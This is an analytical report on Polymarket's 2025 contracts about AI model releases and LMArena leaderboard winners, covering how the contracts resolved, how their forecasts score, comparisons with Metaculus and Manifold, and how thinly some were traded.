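# Polymarket's AI markets in 2025: forecasting accuracy and trading on inside information

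## How the AI contracts worked and how their forecasts are scored

Polymarket is an online exchange where people bet on future events by buying and selling shares in the answers to Yes/No questions. It opened in 2020 and became widely known during the 2024 U.S. presidential campaign. Fortune (2025) reported that millions of people bet more than $3 billion on the result at Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi. In 2025, Polymarket's customers also bet on artificial intelligence, including what day OpenAI would release GPT-5 and which company's model would lead a public leaderboard at the end of the month.

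Many people who never trade on Polymarket read its prices as forecasts. In January 2026 Dow Jones announced that it would show Polymarket's odds in *The Wall Street Journal* and its other publications. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives this as one reason to study how reliable the prices are. For the AI contracts of 2025, reliability depends on how often the prices were right and on whether some traders already knew the outcome. To judge either, it helps to know exactly what a contract paid for and how to score a probability.

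### Shares, prices and probabilities

A contract on Polymarket, which traders also call a market, is one question with two kinds of share, Yes and No. Once the question is resolved, each winning share pays one dollar and each losing share pays nothing. Polymarket pays in USDC, a digital token that tracks the U.S. dollar.

A new contract starts with no shares and no price. Suppose one trader offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share. Together they have put up one dollar, which Polymarket turns into a Yes share for the first trader and a No share for the second. Holders can then sell their shares to newcomers. Polymarket can also match a Yes seller with a No seller, destroy their pair of shares and pay them the dollar behind it. Polymarket's own computers match the orders, but the trades settle on a public blockchain, which records the price, the amount and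 the addresses of both accounts. Outsiders can therefore work out later which account bought what and when.

Trading moves a share's price toward the probability that traders assign to the event. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a Yes share to pay 70 cents on average. If shares cost 60 cents, that person buys, and enough such buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% sells, which pushes the price down. Polymarket tells its users without qualification that prices are probabilities. Fan and colleagues say this holds only if traders are indifferent to risk and value a dollar at settlement as much as a dollar today.

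One can calculate how the second condition fails. If Yes costs 4 cents on a one-year contract for an event with a true chance of 2%, a trader who bets against it buys No at 96 cents and expects to gain 2 cents. The same 96 cents in an account paying 4% interest would earn nearly 4 cents. Traders therefore have little reason to correct the price, and it can stay at double the true chance for months. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis covering 188,509 settled contracts up to December 2025, found a similar pattern across Polymarket, with long shots costing too much, favorites costing too little, and the distortion growing with the time left to settlement. Locked-up money is only one possible cause, since some people also like betting at long odds.

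Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. In its own example, the best offer to buy Yes is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, so the site shows 37%, although nobody can trade at 37 cents. A buyer pays 40 cents, and in an older version of the example only the first 4,200 shares are available at that price and the next ones cost 43. When the two offers are more than 10 cents apart, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old in a rarely traded contract.

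Fees hardly mattered in 2025. Polymarket charged none for years and, according to River Markets, introduced them in stages during 2026. Under the schedule in force until November 20, 2026, a trader who accepted an existing offer on a technology contract paid 0.04 × p × (1 − p) per share, where p is the price in dollars. The fee on 100 shares was $1 at a price of $0.50, and far less at prices near $0 or $1.

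### "By" a date and "on" a date

Every GPT-5 contract had to define "release." Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, preserves the wording of the contract with an August 15, 2025 deadline. That contract paid Yes if OpenAI made GPT-5 available to the general public by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time that day. An open beta counted, as did a rolling waitlist that anyone could join, so the contract could have paid Yes while most people were still waiting to use the model. A closed beta or any other private access did not count, and OpenAI had to announce the release publicly.

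The rule also defined which products counted as GPT-5. Any product with that name qualified (the example given was "ChatGPT-5o"), as did a product under another name if it was recognized as the successor to GPT-4 in the way GPT-4 had followed GPT-3. GPT-4.5 and similar products did not qualify. OpenAI's official statements were the primary evidence, followed by a consensus of credible reporting. Who had to recognize the successor was open to dispute, but that clause was never needed because OpenAI called its model GPT-5.

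Polymarket listed the GPT-5 release question with several deadlines, forming a deadline ladder. Orrery's *Will GPT-5 be released by May 31?* records a contract that resolved No, and others ran to August 10 and August 15. A release by August 10 is also a release by August 15, so the later contract should never cost less. The difference between their prices is the forecast chance of a release after the first deadline and by the second. If the August 10 contract had cost 60 cents and the August 15 contract 75, traders would have been putting a 15% chance on a release from August 11 through August 15.

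Other contracts used the same definition of release but paid Yes only if it fell on a single named date, Eastern time. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. The contract for a release *by* August 15 last traded at 99.9 cents for Yes, while No last traded at about the same price on the contract for a release *on* August 8, according to Struct's record. Anyone who bet in June on an August 8 release lost the whole stake, even though missing by one day from two months away is very good forecasting.

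### The best model at noon

The leaderboard contracts depended on LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Under the rule in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner was the company that owned the model with the highest score on the text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on August 31, 2025. Each company had its own Yes/No contract. If two models tied, the company whose name came first in the alphabet won, so Google would beat xAI. If the site was down at noon, the market stayed open until the site came back.

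"Best AI model" thus had a narrow meaning. A released model did not count until LMArena had scored it, and a lead that ended at eleven that morning did not count either.

It mattered, too, which of two scores the rule named. People voting on LMArena tend to favor long answers with headings, bold type and lists, and the site has a setting, style control, that tries to take this out. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. The ordinary score comes from fitting a strength β to every model so that the formula

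P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

matches the votes as closely as possible. Style control adds terms to the exponent for differences in length and formatting, each with its own fitted weight. Whatever part of a model's success those terms can explain no longer counts toward its β. The length term divides the difference between two answers by their combined length, so 500 against 520 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) barely registers, at 0.02, while 20 against 40 gives 0.33.

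Length had the largest effect. With the control on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjusted score is also an imperfect measure of quality, since some answers are longer because they are better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The August market used the score with style control off. For September, Polymarket also ran a market with style control on and otherwise identical rules, recorded in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* The year-end market, recorded in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, also had style control on, which its rules described as the leaderboard's default. Two markets with nearly the same title could therefore pay out on different companies in the same month, since a contract's rules override its title where they differ.

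### Who decides the outcome

Polymarket leaves settlement to UMA, a separate blockchain system. Under the procedure Polymarket now describes, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the contract resolves that way. An objection requires an equal bond and starts a second round. A second objection sends the question to a vote by holders of UMA's token. A contested case takes four to six days. Polymarket can publish a clarification of the rules in the meantime, but it cannot change the question's basic intent.

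Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that this gives each voter a reason to guess how the others will vote. The system mostly works because the truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to converge on. It is least reassuring when a question's wording can be read two ways.

### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot show whether a price of 70 cents was accurate, so forecasts like this can only be judged in groups. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as their prices imply, which means about 70% of events priced at 70 cents should occur. To check calibration, analysts sort forecasts into bins by price and compare each bin's average price with the share of its events that happened.

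Polymarket's overall forecasting record is decent. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) describes an analysis by the data scientist Alex McCullough that grouped prices into twenty bins. In almost every bin, events happened slightly less often than their prices implied. The Princeton thesis also found long shots overpriced, but it found favorites underpriced, whereas McCullough found them slightly overpriced. The distortion measured in the thesis is modest. Ignoring any constant term, its fitted correction would turn a price of 90 cents into a probability of about 92%. Neither analysis examines the AI contracts separately.

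Calibration alone is easy to achieve without knowing anything. If a quarter of all contracts resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 25% every time is perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone. The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is each stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A price of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25.

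Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The second term remains however good the forecaster is. Even at the ideal price, the expected score is 0.21 for an event with a true chance of 70% and about 0.02 for one with a true chance of 2%. A low Brier score can therefore result from skilled forecasters or easy questions, and telling which requires looking at the questions.

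McCullough calculated a Brier score of 0.0581 for Polymarket's prices twelve hours before the outcome, over some 90,000 predictions, and calls anything under 0.1 great. In the same analysis, contracts with more than $1 million in trading scored 0.0256 at twelve hours and 0.0159 a day ahead. Forecasts should be less accurate further from the outcome, so the better score a day ahead most likely reflects a different mix of questions.

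### The claim of 90 percent

In March 2025 Polymarket made its best-known claim about itself, that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before resolution. The figure came from McCullough's work, which counted a contract as correct if its price was on the right side of 0.5, so a price of 0.51 earned the same credit as a price of 0.99.

CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reported McCullough's acknowledgement that long-running markets look more accurate because they include many outcomes that are plainly not going to happen. ForkLog's *Polymarket's Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert* recounts that the 2024 presidential market listed 17 candidates, including Kanye West, when only two had a real chance. Accuracy was around 80% in head-to-head sports contests, which don't include such unlikely outcomes.

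The right baseline for the 90.4% is the share of No outcomes among the contracts McCullough scored a month ahead. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of all Yes/No contracts settled on Polymarket by September 2026 resolved No, so someone who answered No to everything would have been right 74% of the time. 90.4% is a real improvement on that, but the share of No outcomes among McCullough's contracts could have been well above 74% if they included many fields like those 17 candidates, 16 of whom were certain to lose.

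The AI contracts were especially prone to this. Suppose a model's release had eleven single-day contracts, one for each day from August 5 to August 15, and the model came out on one of those days. A forecaster who always answered No would be right about 10 of the 11, or 91%. The table compares that forecaster with three others.

| Price put on each day | On the right side of 0.5 | Brier score | Release day priced at 0.5 or more |
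|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on every day | 10 of 11 | 0.091 | No |
| 1/11 on every day | 10 of 11 | 0.083 | No |
| 0.40 on the actual day, 0.06 on each other day | 10 of 11 | 0.036 | No |
| 0.60 on the actual day, 0.04 on each other day | 11 of 11 | 0.016 | Yes |

The forecaster in the second row has no idea which day it will be and still gets a Brier score that counts as great on McCullough's scale. The forecaster in the third row knows a good deal, but the accuracy figure doesn't reflect that. Leaderboard markets have the same problem. The September market with style control on had contracts for twelve named companies, and only one could win, so predicting No for every company was right for eleven of the twelve.

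The last column of the table shows recall. Among events that happened, it is the share that the market had priced at 0.5 or more at a stated time beforehand. A forecaster who prices every event below 0.5 gets zero recall. But pricing every event at exactly 0.5 would score 100%, so recall is only useful alongside a measure that penalizes false alarms. Low recall also doesn't prove that the pricing was bad, because when a release is about equally likely to fall on any of eleven days, each day should be priced well below 0.5.

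None of these measures accounts for multiple contracts that depend on the same event. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 settled every contract on the ladder that was still open and all the remaining single-day contracts, so a trader who had the date right would seem to have made many correct forecasts. When the Princeton thesis grouped contracts on the same event to estimate its margins of error, the margins widened enough that two of its results by time horizon lost statistical significance. There were far more AI contracts in 2025 than separate events that settled them.

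## The 2025 record: release dates and leaderboard winners

Large sums on Polymarket could depend on very few events, and nearly $8 million in trades depended on the day OpenAI chose to release GPT-5. Struct lists about $2 million in trades on the contract for a release by July 31, $872,000 on the contract for August 5, $3 million for August 10, and $1 million each for August 15 and August 31. The first two dates passed without a release. OpenAI launched the model on August 7 (Fortune, 2025), and the three later contracts paid Yes.

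The table gives prices and outcomes for three model releases and three leaderboard dates. Most of the cells are empty because news reports rarely quote a price at a fixed time before the outcome. An analyst could recover the missing prices from the blockchain.

| Question | Outcome | 30 days before | 7 days before | 1 day before | Prices at other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 release | August 7 | Missing | Missing | Missing | 75% for a release by August 10, during release week |
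| Gemini 3 release | November 18 | Missing | Missing | 69%, exact deadline unclear | Missing |
| GPT-5.2 release | December 11 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Best model, end of January | Unconfirmed | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Best model, end of August | Google | Missing | Missing | Missing | Google about 25% before GPT-5's launch, about 80% a day after it |
| Best model, end of 2025 | Google | Missing | Missing | Missing | Google 36% in early January, 66% on August 28, 89% after Gemini 3's launch |

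Even the available prices are a poor sample, because journalists tend to quote odds that are high or have just moved. Final prices are easier to find, but scoring them would overstate the traders' accuracy. According to Struct, Yes shares in the August 5 contract last traded at 0.1 cents, as did Yes shares in a contract on Gemini 3 coming out on November 17, the day before its actual release. A price of 0.001 on something that doesn't happen gets a near-perfect Brier score of one millionth, but those last trades probably took place when the day was over or nearly over and anyone could see that the model wasn't out.

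### Three releases, one usable price

During the week of GPT-5's release, Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025) reported that Polymarket priced a release by Sunday, August 10 at 75%. That forecast earns a good Brier score, (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. But it came after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared on Theo Von's podcast and posted about the model on X, and after details had leaked to the press. A careful reader of the news might have reached a similar number without the market.

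Google announced Gemini 3, its next flagship model, on November 18 (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*). A day earlier, *Google Gemini 3 Dropping This Month?* (Malik, 2025) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had replied to a 69% Polymarket forecast of the release with two "thinking" emojis. Users had been spotting the model inside Google products for several days. The forecast favored a release, which soon followed, but nobody can score it without knowing its exact deadline, because a contract for a release on November 17 paid nothing while one for a release by November 22 would have paid in full.

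OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting on a release by December 13. This report has no price for that market, and the accounts' profit doesn't show how likely other traders thought the release was.

The release record contains only one price with a known deadline, and that price was quoted within days of the event. This isn't enough to judge how well Polymarket's traders forecast release dates in general.

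### Reading a deadline ladder

In a ladder, the price of the last deadline is the chance that the event happens by that date. Dividing an earlier deadline's price by that last price gives the chance that the event happens by the earlier date, if it happens by the last one. The table shows this calculation for GPT-5 as of the start of release week. Only the 75% for August 10 is a real price, and the other three are invented.

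| Deadline | Price | Chance of release by then, if by August 31 | Chance of release since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| August 10 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| August 15 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| August 31 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The remaining 0.04 is the chance of no release by August 31. The conditional chances depend on the last deadline offered. If Polymarket had also offered a December 31 deadline at 0.99, the conditional chance for August 10 would be 0.75/0.99, or 0.76.

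Fan and colleagues also estimate probabilities for dates between a ladder's deadlines. They assume that, if the event hasn't happened yet, it is equally likely to happen on each day of the interval. In the example, the chance of no release falls from 85% at the end of August 5 to 25% at the end of August 10. This corresponds to a daily chance of release of about 22%, which puts the chance of a release by the end of August 7 at 48%.

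To score a whole ladder they use the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the prices gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores zero and everything else is negative. GPT-5 came out between August 5 and August 10, an interval with a probability of 0.60 in the example, so the score is log₂ 0.60 = −0.74. This splits exactly into two parts, because 0.60 is 0.96 (the chance that the release happens by August 31) times 0.625 (the chance that it falls in that interval, if it happens):

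log₂ 0.60 = log₂ 0.96 + log₂ 0.625 = −0.06 − 0.68

Nearly all of the lost score comes from uncertainty about the date.

### Whether and when, in geopolitics

Fan and colleagues applied this split to Polymarket's contracts on geopolitical conflicts. They grouped 1,551 contracts into 338 ladders and calculated daily scores for the 282 with at least two actively traded deadlines. For each part of the score, they measured how much the prices improved on a simpler forecast. The simpler forecast of whether an event would happen was how often events at a similar distance from their last deadline had happened. The simpler forecast of when it would happen kept the market's overall chance but spread it over the remaining time at a constant daily rate.

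The prices gained 0.25 bits a day on whether an event would happen and 0.04 bits a day on when it would happen. (A gain of one bit means giving twice the probability to what actually happened.) About one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, and the margin of error on that part includes zero. Of the timing gain, 96% came from days when traders already thought the event at least 50% likely.

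Fan and colleagues also looked up the prices of contracts on 208 unscheduled events one day before the first public report of each. Contracts on 193 of the events were trading by then, and 109 of those (56%) were priced at 0.5 or higher. For central-bank rate decisions, whose dates are public in advance, all 51 met that threshold a day ahead. Seven days ahead, the shares were 43% for the unscheduled events and 98% for the rate decisions. Prices also varied widely by type of event, with a median a day ahead of 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls, and 0.32 for both military strikes and ceasefires.

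The U.S. strike on Iran on February 28, 2026 shows why reading a single price can mislead. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents, and the contract for a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but gave it only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of happening by February 28 if it happened by December 31. They had made the opposite error in mid-January, when the contract for a strike by January 31 reached 78 cents and then paid nothing.

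Reading the whole ladder produces more accurate warnings than reading single contracts, but misses more events. If a probability of at least 0.5 counts as a warning that an event will happen within seven days, 44.5% of the warnings from whole ladders were right, compared with 24.1% of those from single contracts. The ladders warned of only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for single contracts.

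Across accounts and ladders, gains and losses from the timing of events totaled $836 million, more than the $662 million from whether events happened. A small group of large accounts made most of the timing profit. But knowing what any group of accounts had bought over the previous day didn't improve a forecast made from current prices alone.

Fan and colleagues studied only geopolitical events, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI models. A model release is somewhere between a rate decision and an air strike. The company picks the date privately, but it has no enemy to surprise and often wants people to guess that a release is coming. Diplomatic talks may be the closest match, and traders priced those well, so the 56% could be too pessimistic for releases.

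The one-eighth figure probably doesn't carry over either. Few people in the summer of 2025 doubted that OpenAI would eventually release GPT-5, so the prices contained little new information about whether it would. Timing would make up a larger share of their information even if traders were no better at predicting dates than they are in geopolitics. The arithmetic of the ladder does carry over, so a low price on the nearest deadline may only mean that traders expect a later release.

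### The August reversal

The August leaderboard market also depended on GPT-5. Google was in the lead at the start of the month. According to a chart described by the newsletter Generative AI, Polymarket's traders gave Google about a 60% chance in early June of having the best model at the end of July, and about 98% by late July. But they expected OpenAI to lead by the end of August, and just before GPT-5 came out, Google's price in the August market was only about 25%. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists an account that bought No on OpenAI at an average of 26.8 cents, so at some point a Yes share cost around 73 cents.

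LMArena published GPT-5's scores at launch. GPT-5 ranked first with style control on, but the August contract required scores with it off, and on those Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 1471 to 1462. On the usual scale for such ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the votes between the two models. This lead reversed the market, and within a day Google's price was about 80%.

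Even people following closely confused the two rankings. In an August 8 Hacker News discussion, *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*, the blogger whose post had started the thread thought Google's price had jumped because traders expected Gemini 3 that month. When told that the older Gemini was already ahead, the blogger replied that GPT-5 surely led with style control off. Another reader remembered seeing GPT-5 in first place the night before. The likely explanation, found in a fuller copy of the thread on Frontpage, is that this reader had opened the leaderboard with style control on.

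Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, made money from the same confusion. According to *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025), McCoy noticed that people were misreading the ranking, bet $4,500 that Gemini would be the best AI that month, and made $10,000 within hours by selling as others realized their mistake. Raab describes him as a Kalshi trader, so he probably placed the bet there, but the profit is consistent with the price swing on Polymarket. At 25 cents, $4,500 buys 18,000 shares, which sell for $14,400 at 80 cents, a profit of $9,900.

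Traders seem to have made two errors. Before the launch, they overestimated how GPT-5 would score, which is perhaps forgivable since nine points decided the outcome. After the launch, some of them misread the leaderboard, even though both it and the market's rules were public. Trades like McCoy's correct this second kind of error.

Google's price stopped at about 80% because GPT-5's score could still rise, or another company could release a better model, in the remaining three weeks. Neither happened in time, and Google won. On the Google contract, the early price of 25% scores 0.56 and the later price of 80% scores 0.04. Someone who looked only at prices from the last week of August would have missed the early error.

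### The year-end market

Polymarket's traders had no clear favorite at the start of 2025. Mantic's *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena*, a copy of a question from the play-money site Manifold, includes a comment from a week into January that lists Polymarket's prices for the end of the year as Google 36%, OpenAI 33%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 10%. Google and OpenAI were tied for first place on LMArena at the time, so the traders more or less expected the current standings to hold, with some allowance for Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released.

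Google finished the year on top. Adding up the squared errors over the four companies gives

(1 − 0.36)² + 0.33² + 0.12² + 0.10² = 0.543

The other companies together had about 9%, which adds at most 0.008 to the score. A summed score like this runs from 0 (best) to 2. Giving twelve companies equal chances would have scored 0.917, so the January prices were informative. But they weren't especially accurate, since splitting the probability evenly between Google and OpenAI would have scored 0.50, slightly better than the market. The same prices would have scored 0.603 if OpenAI had won, so one year's result is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good or lucky.

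Averaged over twelve contracts, the January score shrinks to 0.045 and the score for equal chances to 0.076, both great on McCullough's scale.

The forecast improved as the year went on. On August 28, PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) reported Polymarket prices of 66% for Google, 16% for OpenAI and 14% for xAI, for a score of about 0.16. Kalshi's prices that day were 58%, 19% and 17%, with 2% each for Anthropic and Meta, for a score of 0.24. Polymarket did better because its traders were more confident in Google, the eventual winner, but this is weak evidence of skill on a single event. Just after the Gemini 3 launch, The Daily Upside quoted Polymarket at 89% for Google, for a score of no more than 0.024.

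The odds swung more during the year than those three dates suggest. Kubinec (2025), in *Prediction markets*, reviews the year mostly using Kalshi's prices. Traders there favored ChatGPT when the market opened in November 2024. In March, around the release of Grok 3, they put Grok at 35% for two weeks, ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini, before it fell back. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, the odds that a Chinese model would take first place passed 40%. By late December, no Chinese model had done so, and the odds were about 2%. Kubinec doesn't give Polymarket's price for DeepSeek in January.

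Four launches are too few to show whether traders tend to overreact to them. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 fit that pattern, and the excitement before GPT-5 fits it loosely. Gemini 3 doesn't, because traders raised Google's chances sharply after that launch and were right. People also remember surges that collapsed more readily than justified ones.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2, its last chance to overtake Google, three weeks before the deadline. According to a comment on another Manifold question, copied by Mantic, it ranked 14th on LMArena's text leaderboard, below GPT-5.1. Anyone who knew the release date in advance could still have lost money by assuming a newer model would rank higher.

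### Votes as a measure of quality

A former chief technology officer of the forecasting website Metaculus argues in Asterisk (2026) that LMArena doesn't measure anything worth forecasting. LMArena counts votes instead of scoring models on tasks, and according to the essay, AI experts don't consider it a credible measure. The essayist puts trading on which lab will have the top model at about $25 million across dozens of markets, and finds nothing in those markets that would help a person choose a model, a company choose a supplier or an official choose a regulation. The essayist now runs a company that sells AI forecasts and competes with prediction markets, but LMArena's own results support the criticism. In August the same votes put OpenAI first under one setting and Google first under another.

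A market can forecast a flawed measure well. Traders in the August market were betting on the number LMArena would show at noon on August 31, so their prices should be judged against that number. If LMArena's voters like long answers with headings, a good trader takes that into account. Similarly, a weather forecaster predicting the reading of a badly placed thermometer should include its error.

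The reply defends the traders, but it doesn't justify everything people say about their prices. A price of 80% for Google in August supported only the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro or another Google model would probably still be a few points ahead three weeks later, in a vote with style control off. That is much narrower than the claim by Jack Such, a spokesperson for Kalshi, who told PYMNTS that Kalshi's markets serve as a "source of truth" on AI progress, among other things.

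## Other forecasters, thin trading and large accounts

In 2025, people could also get probabilities for AI releases from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting websites that don't require users to stake real money. Both ran many of the same questions as Polymarket. If their forecasts were as good as Polymarket's, betting real money added little to the quality of the forecasts.

### Medians and play money

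Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities instead of placing bets. The site publishes the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent entries, and calls it the community prediction. Because a median is the middle value, one extreme forecast barely moves it. On a question about a date, each forecaster enters a full probability distribution, and the combined curve gives the chance of the event by any day, like a deadline ladder with a rung for every day. Researchers at Metaculus score these curves by averaging the Brier scores of all the "by this date" forecasts that a curve contains.

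Manifold is a market that uses play money. Users write most of the questions, and traders deal with an automated market maker, a formula that raises the price as people buy and quotes one even when hardly anyone is interested. Someone who corrects a bad price earns only play money and some reputation.

### GPT-5 on three sites

The closest match to Polymarket's release contracts is Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), which had 113 forecasters. Its closing median was August 12, five days after the release, and the middle half of the distribution ran from August 3 to September 3. Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5* had 599 traders betting on a series of release deadlines. The surviving copy is undated but predates August.

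| GPT-5 released | Metaculus, at closing | Manifold, before August | Polymarket, release week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | Just under 25% | 24% | Already ruled out |
| By August 10 | About 45% | No such deadline | 75% |
| By August 31 | About 73% | 75% | Missing |
| By the end of 2025 | 94.5% | 92% | Missing |

The 45% and 73% are estimates based on the assumption that Metaculus' probability is spread evenly between its published quartiles. The three sites' rules differed slightly. Manifold required a broad release, free or at a reasonable price, whereas an open waitlist was enough for Polymarket. OpenAI's launch on August 7 satisfied all three sets of rules.

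On the August 10 deadline, Polymarket's 75% scores 0.06 and Metaculus' 45% scores 0.30. Even the 45% overstates Metaculus' accuracy, because more than half of it was on dates before August 3, and GPT-5 had not come out by then. Either the closing forecast dates from before August 3, or it still included many people who hadn't updated. It also looks very similar to Manifold's forecast from before August. Polymarket's traders, who had money at stake that week, seem to have taken in the leaks and Sam Altman's hints faster. This is only one event, and without a Polymarket price from July, nobody can tell whether its traders were also better a month ahead.

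A bigger crowd didn't help Metaculus. Its question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) drew 1,229 forecasters and closed with a median of August 14, two days after the release median. The announcement median should have been no later than the release median, because OpenAI could hardly release GPT-5 to the public before announcing it.

Manifold's user-written rules need even more careful reading. An undated copy of Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) shows a 19% chance of release, with 53 traders, which would score 0.04. Its title says "before" July 31, but its rule says "on or before." Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* excluded a staged release that began with a smaller version. If OpenAI restricted access, a Yes required that most existing paying accounts in at least four of the listed countries could use the model. The same launch could easily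 have resolved Yes on Polymarket and No in this market.

### The year-end leaderboard on Manifold

Polymarket's January forecast of which company would lead LMArena at the end of the year was much more accurate than Manifold's. A copy of Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, dating from mid-January at the latest, shows OpenAI at 60% and Google at 16%, with 65 traders. Polymarket had the two nearly level, with Google slightly ahead. Summed over the companies, Manifold's squared error was 1.08, which is twice Polymarket's 0.54 and higher than the error from giving twelve companies equal chances.

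The tie rules explain at most part of the gap. Google and OpenAI were tied for first at the time. If they had stayed tied, Polymarket would have paid Google shares in full because Google comes first alphabetically, while this Manifold question would have paid half for each company. Splitting a tie can at most halve the value of a Google share, so Manifold's 16% corresponds to no more than 32% under Polymarket's rule, which is still below Polymarket's price of 36%.

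Manifold also had a second question on the same leaderboard, with joint winners in a tie and the site checked at midnight instead of noon. An undated copy at Mantic shows Google at 45% and OpenAI at 24%, with 31 traders. Later copies of the first question, in which Google rises to 52% and then 82%, are also undated. Leaderboard odds could reverse within a day, as they did in August, so these figures can't be reliably matched to Polymarket's prices.

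Metaculus has no matching forecast for the year-end leaderboard. The closest comparison from unpaid forecasters is on Good Judgment Open, a free site run by the forecasting company Good Judgment. In its question *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), 67 people forecast the leader as of November 14, 2025. Their final forecast gave Google a 93% chance, and Google did rank first, but forecasting closed only hours before the ranking was checked.

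### Comparisons over many questions

A couple of matched questions are too few to rank three websites, so larger comparisons are useful even if they aren't about AI. *Calibration City*, by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, describes one called Brier.fyi, which groups equivalent questions from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and scores the sites against each other within each group. Across 931 linked markets, no site was best on every topic. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus was strongest on science. Questions about AI model releases partly resemble both science questions and corporate news, so it isn't obvious which of these results applies to them.

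Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by people it calls Superforecasters, ran its own test against Polymarket. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compares the two on 25 central-bank meetings, where the outcome was a rate rise, a cut or no change. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the Superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159. Because that average gives more weight to long-running questions, Karvetski also weighted every meeting equally. The Superforecasters then scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126.

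The design is fair because it matches questions and days, but Karvetski works for Good Judgment. The 1,756 forecasts also cover only 25 meetings, so there are only 25 outcomes, none of them about AI. Central banks publish their meeting dates, so the test doesn't measure skill at predicting timing, the hardest part of forecasting a model release.

Comparisons of Brier scores are misleading when the forecasts cover different questions or were made at different stages. In an older analysis of 64 Yes/No questions about AI, Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 for its community prediction. McCullough's score for Polymarket was 0.0581, which looks more than three times as good because lower scores are better. But the two scores cover different questions, and McCullough used prices from twelve hours before the outcome, while Metaculus averaged over the whole time each question was open. In a simulation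 by the Metaculus researchers, perfectly calibrated forecasts on those 64 questions scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

Dan Schwarz, the former Metaculus executive who wrote the Asterisk essay on prediction markets, tried to compare the real-money sites with Manifold and Metaculus and found too few questions in common. Schwarz concludes that Polymarket and Kalshi haven't demonstrated an advantage over the older methods. For AI, nearly all the evidence comes from the GPT-5 and January leaderboard comparisons, which both favor Polymarket.

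### How thin the trading was

Trading in the AI contracts ranged from respectable to almost nonexistent. Struct's records give these totals.

| Contract | Volume | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Google best at year-end | $6 million | 12,396 |
| GPT-5 by August 10 | $3 million | 1,481 |
| GPT-5 by July 31 | $2 million | 2,508 |
| GPT-5 by August 31 | $1 million | 1,260 |
| GPT-5 by August 15 | $1 million | 1,104 |
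| Mistral best at year-end | $447,000 | 531 |
| GPT-5 on August 6 only | $245,000 | 307 |
| OpenAI best at year-end, style control on | $139,000 | 676 |
| GPT-5 on August 5 only | $24,000 | 108 |
| Mistral third-best at year-end | $7,000 | 53 |

Adding up the trader counts would count some people more than once, because they traded several contracts. One account, for example, appears among the last 25 trades listed for each of four GPT-5 contracts.

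In a thin contract a modest order can move the price a long way. Suppose the best offer to buy Yes is 36 cents and these Yes shares are for sale (the numbers are invented):

| Price | Shares for sale | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 500 | $200 |
| 44 cents | 800 | $352 |
| 50 cents | 1,000 | $500 |
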